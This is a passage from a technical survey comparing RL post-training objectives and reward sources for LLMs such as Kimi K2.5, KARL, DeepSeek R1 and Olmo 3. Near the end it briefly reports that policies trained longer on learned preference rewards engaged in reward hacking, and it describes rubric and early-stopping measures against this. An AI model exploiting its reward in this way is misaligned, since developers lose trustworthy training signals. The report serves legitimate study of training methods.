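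K2's responses do not come purely from the reference policy, for two reasons. The sampling temperature starts high and is lowered later in training. The system also pauses long responses that are unfinished at the end of a round and resumes them in the next, so the beginning of such a response comes from an older policy than its end. In principle, regression works with both, although the source of the data also affects the solution when the mean reward is used as the constant.

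*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies the Kimi loss with the earlier APA loss and cites both as evidence that it works on old data without a separate correction. Moonshot's next model weakens that reading. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the new objective sums the following over the tokens of each response, and training maximises it:

clip(w_i) · A − β ℓ_i².

Here w_i is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the previous one, ℓ_i is the logarithm of w_i, and A is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward.

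The new objective is closer to the old one than it looks. Expanding the old squared loss for a whole response gives

(A − βℓ)² = A² − 2β · (Aℓ − (β/2)ℓ²),

so minimising it is the same as maximising Aℓ − (β/2)ℓ². At the start of a batch, w_i and ℓ_i have the same gradient, so both objectives take the same first step. They separate afterwards, because K2.5 weights each token by w_i, clips that weight, and penalises tokens one at a time.

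Penalising tokens individually makes the penalty much weaker when many of them drift in the same direction. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.01, giving the whole response a log-ratio of 10. The old penalty is (β/2) × 10² = 50β. The new one is β × 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1β, and clipping would have no effect unless its range were narrower than 1%. K2.5's objective therefore restrains sudden changes in single tokens much more than gradual changes in whole responses, which the convergence theorems limit.

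Moonshot made the change for stability, because the mismatch between generation and training software makes the data more off-policy than the schedule alone would. K2.5's training objective therefore drops the reward gradient of any token whose probability ratio leaves the permitted range, regardless of the sign of its advantage, whereas PPO's clipping depends on that sign. Moonshot calls this clipping essential for long tasks with many tool calls.

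### The opposite conclusion at Databricks

Databricks faced the same mismatch between generation and training software and drew the opposite conclusion. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a document collection. Databricks trained it from GLM 4.5 Air, a mixture-of-experts model, using OAPL, the squared loss that Ritter and colleagues tested on mathematics and code. Databricks reports that training was stable without clipping importance weights, deleting old data, or replaying the model's routing decisions, all of which other teams have used to stabilise GRPO on mixture-of-experts models.

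Databricks says it also made this choice because each round trains on one large, fixed batch of responses from the reference policy, so several runs with different hyperparameters can share the batch. It reset the reference policy between rounds, ran at most three rounds, and found that the first already gave a noticeably better model.

Developers' experience does not yet settle whether a squared loss makes clipping unnecessary. The two reports do not contradict each other outright, because K2.5 is about ten times larger than the other model, its training covers many more kinds of task, and the loss it replaced used a different constant.

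The final agent matched Claude Opus 4.6 on Databricks' own set of six search benchmarks when it combined ten parallel attempts. That result reflects the synthetic training questions and the extra computation at test time as well as the loss, so it cannot be used to compare objectives.

KARL's training also departs from the formula behind its loss when searches are long. When the history grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Training then splits the search into separate prompt–response pairs, including one for each summary, and gives every pair the reward of the whole search and the constant of the original question. A search with two summaries becomes five pairs. If the model met every target exactly, the total log-ratio of that search would be five times what π* prescribes, as if β were five times smaller. A version closer to path consistency learning would estimate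 a new constant at each summary, so that each segment's target reflected only the progress made within it.

Databricks ran an ablation comparing two ways to combine tasks. Training on two search tasks at once gave about the same results on those tasks as training two specialists and distilling them into one model, but joint training generalised better to tasks outside the training set.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained specialist policies for its next model, using reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. The newsletter arxiviq explains in *Kimi K3* that Moonshot then distilled these specialists into a single model by giving it a capped reward based on the probabilities the relevant specialist assigned to the single model's responses.

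This last stage is related to the penalised objective. Without a cap, the usual reward for such distillation is log(π_teacher(y)/π(y)), which averages to −KL(π ‖ π_teacher). If the teacher were exactly π*, maximising this average would be the same as maximising J_β, but with the teacher's probabilities in place of rewards. A real teacher only approximates π*, and the student inherits its errors.

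### Moving references and vanishing penalties

DeepSeek trains its reasoning models with GRPO. For R1-Zero, which learned from rewards without first being fine-tuned on demonstrations, DeepSeek used a KL weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, resetting it about 25 times over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek explained that a policy moves far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models and ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, as examples of the resets they analyse.

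DeepSeek's training only loosely resembles the setting of their theorem. The guarantee for a policy gradient with resets uses a KL weight about as large as the largest reward. DeepSeek's rewards were of order 1, so its KL weight was roughly a thousand times smaller than the guarantee's. The theorem also needs far more than DeepSeek's 400 gradient steps between resets to solve each round accurately. R1-Zero shows that training with resets can work at scale, but it does not confirm the theorem's explanation, since a penalty this weak may have had little effect.

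DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did much worse at the default value of λ, a setting that controls how it uses its critic's predictions to estimate advantages. PPO nearly caught up after DeepSeek tuned λ, which is a reason to distrust comparisons in which only one method was tuned.

In later reports, developers treat the penalty as optional for some tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek kept GRPO but multiplied the k3 estimate by the importance weight, the correction that Zhang and colleagues had derived. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none often worked better for mathematics. Ai2 removed the penalty from the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 and reported that this allowed larger updates without destabilising training.

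The Kimi models keep a penalty, but it only measures distance from the previous round's policy, so it doesn't hold the final model near the starting one. For K2, Moonshot added a partial substitute, a loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples meant to stop the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the training tasks.

### How completely each batch is used

The theorems assume that each round comes close to solving its optimization problem. R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 responses at a time, divided them into 16 batches and took one gradient step on each batch. Each response was therefore used only once, and the last step used responses from a policy 15 updates old. OAPL comes much closer to solving each regression. In Ritter and colleagues' programming experiment, it took hundreds of gradient steps on a fixed batch.

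The optimiser also affects the training step. Moonshot trains with Muon, which transforms the accumulated gradient of each weight matrix so that its main directions have similar sizes. Even on fresh data, where a squared loss and a penalised policy gradient have the same gradient, Muon's step is neither a plain gradient step nor a natural-gradient step.

Developers come closer to meeting the theory's requirements on coverage. Moonshot selects problems of moderate difficulty for K2, judged by how often the fine-tuned model solves them in several attempts. Databricks generates several answers to each synthetic question and drops the questions that the model always or never gets right. Both developers do this to get a stronger training signal, but removing unsolved problems also improves response coverage. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, dropping the hardest one reduces the coverage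 figure from about 102 to 2. This improvement applies only to the remaining prompts and does not help the model learn the problems that were dropped.

### Checkable answers and preferences

Most of these recipes use different rewards for different tasks, and the source of the reward affects how far developers are willing to optimise it. R1-Zero's rewards came from rules that checked the final answer and the format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it expected the policy to exploit them.

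R1 also had to be helpful and harmless, which no simple rule can check. Its final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training on them led to reward hacking. The helpfulness labels came from another DeepSeek model that compared pairs of responses, so they reflected human preferences only indirectly. Stopping early limited how far the policy could move towards the reward model's mistakes, as the KL penalty does in the derivation.

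For open-ended requests, K2 acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its responses against written rubrics, some from human annotators. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference datasets, then kept updating it on tasks with checkable answers, hoping the improvement would carry over to subjective tasks. For K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit. Within each model, the policy objective is the same for checkable and subjective tasks, and only the reward changes.

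KARL's rewards fall between the two types. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. This check is more objective than a general preference, but the training questions and reference answers are synthetic, and Databricks uses another model to filter out ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

Ai2's recipes use a different objective for each kind of signal. Tülu 3, from 2024, starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and ends with PPO on mathematics problems and on instructions whose completion a program can check. In Ai2's tests on preference data, PPO reached average scores similar to DPO's but needed much more computation, so Ai2 chose DPO for that stage. The similar scores differ from the results of the summarisation experiments described earlier, where DPO trailed PPO by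 about nine points.

Olmo 3 Think keeps the same order of stages but builds each preference pair by having a large model write the preferred response and a much smaller one write the rejected response, so Ai2 doesn't judge individual answers. Ai2 found that DPO on these pairs improved the model, although supervised training on the preferred responses alone made it worse. Reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the supervised fine-tuned model.

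These pairs violate the assumptions behind DPO's equivalence to RLHF. Neither response comes from the reference policy, and the labels always favour the larger model. As a result, the length of training matters as much as β, and the resulting policy is not an estimate of π* for any human reward. DPO is useful here because the contrast between a stronger and a weaker model moves the policy in a good direction, and the next stage can correct the policy with rewards from checkable answers.
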